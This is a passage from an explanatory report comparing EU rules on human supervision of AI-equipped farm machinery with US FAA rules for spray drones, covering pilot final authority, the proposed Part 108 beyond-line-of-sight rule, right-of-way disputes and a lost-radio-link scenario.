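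Even after 2028, the duty will cover only some farm AI. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is the product itself or performs a safety function, and if the product needs an outside conformity assessment because of risks to health or safety. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for convenience, performance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger people. A camera that stops a robot in front of a person may therefore count as high-risk, but one that only finds weeds probably will not. If it does not, a farmer's ability to overrule the weed detector will depend on the manufacturer and the market.

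Tractors were already on the list of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future rules on AI safety components in tractors, but sets no deadline like the one for machinery.

### The pilot in command of a spray drone

In the United States, a spray drone is an aircraft, so its operator has an authority developed for pilots in cockpits. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary. The European supervisor has no comparable power to override the machine's safety functions.

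Part 107, which covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds, gives the same final authority to a remote pilot in command. It also sets conditions that make the authority usable:

- She must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules.
- She or a visual observer must watch the drone in flight, and she must be able to see it herself.
- She must ensure that it poses no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if she loses control of it for any reason.

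Many spray drones weigh more than 55 pounds with a full tank. Their operators need an exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and fly under the general rules, including Section 91.3, with the changes the exemption allows. Operators who dispense pesticides from the air also come under Part 137, which the FAA wrote for crop-dusting planes and helicopters. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators.

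### What the pilot can override in a programmed flight

Most of a spray drone's flight is automatic. The pilot marks the field's boundary and obstacles, and sets the height, speed, spacing between passes and dose. The software calculates the route, and the drone takes off, follows the route and switches the pump on and off. The pilot can typically pause the drone, fly it by hand, stop the spray, call it back or land it.

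She therefore has a tractor driver's wide range of options and a view from the edge of the field. But pausing gains her less time, because a hovering drone keeps draining its battery. At 15 mph the drone also covers 6.7 m a second, so if she takes two seconds to notice a walker and press the button, it will have flown more than 13 m closer.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee technical control either. Software may force a landing when the battery is nearly empty, or block the drone from entering a restricted area. The pilot remains responsible for the flight even when the software overrides her commands. She can deal with this only before take-off, by learning what the drone does automatically and leaving enough battery and space for it.

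### Part 108 and the end of the pilot

Keeping the drone in sight limits how far one person can work. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, lower-risk services, including agricultural work, would need an operating permit, while riskier operations with heavier or faster drones or larger fleets would need a certificate with stricter requirements.

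The proposal is written for drones that fly themselves. Staff would tell a drone to change its route or land, for example, but would not steer it manually. The proposal also replaces the pilot in command with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the company's flights as a whole, and a flight coordinator, who oversees flights in progress and intervenes when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

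This brings the American coordinator close to the European supervisor, because both choose from a few commands and leave the machine to carry them out. There is a good argument for this when the drone is out of sight, since a person flying by hand from delayed video would probably do worse than the automation. On a farm, however, an employee may be standing beside the field with a clear view of the drone and could use manual control well. Giving it up is therefore a greater loss there than on a parcel flight across a city.

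The workload may also become a problem if a coordinator oversees many drones. Suppose she has ten in the air, and each needs a two-minute decision twice an hour. Those decisions would take 40 minutes of each hour, and the queueing formula used earlier for tractors gives an average wait of two minutes. A stopped tractor can wait that long, but a drone with ten minutes of battery would use a fifth of it waiting.

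Part 108 would also change the rules on spraying. Part 137 would no longer apply to drones, according to Jones's *Part 108 Briefing* (2026). In support of this change, AAPCO's *Part 108 Briefing For UAS AG* (2026) cites a 2024 National Academies finding that "regulatory incompatibilities" delay certification. Operators would still have to follow pesticide labels. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes Part 108 as a separate route that complements Part 107, so the remote pilot would presumably keep final authority over flights within sight.

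### A rule that is still not final

The FAA has repeatedly missed its dates for the final rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a presidential order of June 2025 called for the rule within 240 days, by 1 February 2026. In March, AAPCO expected it within 90 days. The FAA sent the rule to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted at the time that the rule's contents were not public.

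Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the Part 108 rule, 16 months after the proposal. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule was still under review as that date approached. Spray-drone operators therefore cannot yet rely on Part 108, and the pilot in command keeps her authority.

Drone companies object to the delay. Keller Cliffton, who runs the delivery company Zipline, told a panel at an industry event that investors stay away when they can't tell what the rules will be. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, replied that the department had taken longer to avoid tying the rule to technology that might soon be out of date, and that the final version would be very close to what was already public. If he is right, the final rule will keep the coordinator with limited commands, though only the published text can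 confirm this.

### Who gives way in the air

Pilots of crop-dusting planes have a more serious objection than the delay. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that the proposal would presumptively give Part 108 drones the right of way over crewed aircraft. The drone would have to yield in four cases:

- The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, either by ADS-B Out, the standard aviation system, or by another approved device.
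- It is in the controlled airspace around larger airports (Class B or C).
- It is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is flying over an area in the highest category of population density.

A spray plane without such a device, working over a remote field, meets none of these conditions, so its pilot would be legally responsible for avoiding the drone, though she would have very little ability to do so. At 140 mph the plane covers 63 m a second. If she first saw the drone from 300 m, she would have less than five seconds to recognise it and turn, while flying just above the crop and watching for power lines.

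The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents operators of crewed spray aircraft, has raised concerns about right of way and collisions with drones. Jones classes such opposition among "straw man" arguments and replies that critics who say drones ignore safety overlook the risk tests behind existing exemptions. This answers a general charge of carelessness but not the association's specific concerns. Drones have so far flown in sight of a pilot who can land them when she hears a plane, so the tests are weak evidence about flights that nobody on the ground is watching.

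More than half of the first round of comments concerned the right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA took further comments on it in January and February 2026, including on portable devices that would make a plane electronically visible. A cheap device would be the best compromise for farm work, because a drone can yield to its signal automatically, while a pilot has to see the drone before she can yield. AVweb also reports that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, which suggests that crop-dusters are not only defending their business.

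### A lost connection beside a road

Suppose a robot sprayer in Europe and a spray drone in the United States each lose their radio link while spraying the edge of a field beside a public road.

Under the European regulation, losing the link must not make the robot dangerous. Its protective devices must either remain fully effective or stop it, and it must not start unexpectedly when the link returns. The robot must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so it has to stop even if its own sensors still work. The sprayer must not leak after spraying stops.

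The regulation doesn't specify how quickly a lost link makes the supervisory function inactive. Under a strict reading, the robot would have to stop at every gap in mobile coverage, which farmers in hilly country would find hard to accept. Since the supervision is "non permanent", a manufacturer could argue for a short delay, like the one the regulation allows remote-controlled machines. With a ten-second delay, a robot travelling at 8 km/h would go another 22 m. That is tolerable along the edge of a field, but a robot about to turn onto the road should stop at once.

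The American pilot can't rely on a legal requirement to stop, because a drone can't switch off in the air. She must prevent undue hazard if she loses control of it, so she has to plan for a lost link before take-off. She might set the drone to stop spraying and return to a landing place on the field's side of the road, so that it doesn't cross traffic. If she has chosen badly, she can see what is going wrong and warn people, but she can't exercise her final authority over the drone until the link returns.

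| | European field robot from 2027 | American drone flown in sight | Drone under the proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands before the failure | Stop, start, move to safety | Everything, including flying by hand | Simplified commands, no manual steering |
| What the person sees afterwards | The last picture received | The drone and the road | The last data received |
| What the machine does | Stops | Follows the response set before take-off | Follows its programmed response |
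| Before it sprays again | Supervisor needs a view of the working area | Pilot checks by eye | Coordinator decides from the data available |

In this example, the European requirement protects passers-by better because it doesn't depend on one person's planning, and a robot stopped in a field is nearly harmless. It works less well if the link fails while the robot is crossing the road. A literal ban on operating would then leave the robot in traffic, and the supervisor couldn't command it to move to a safe position.
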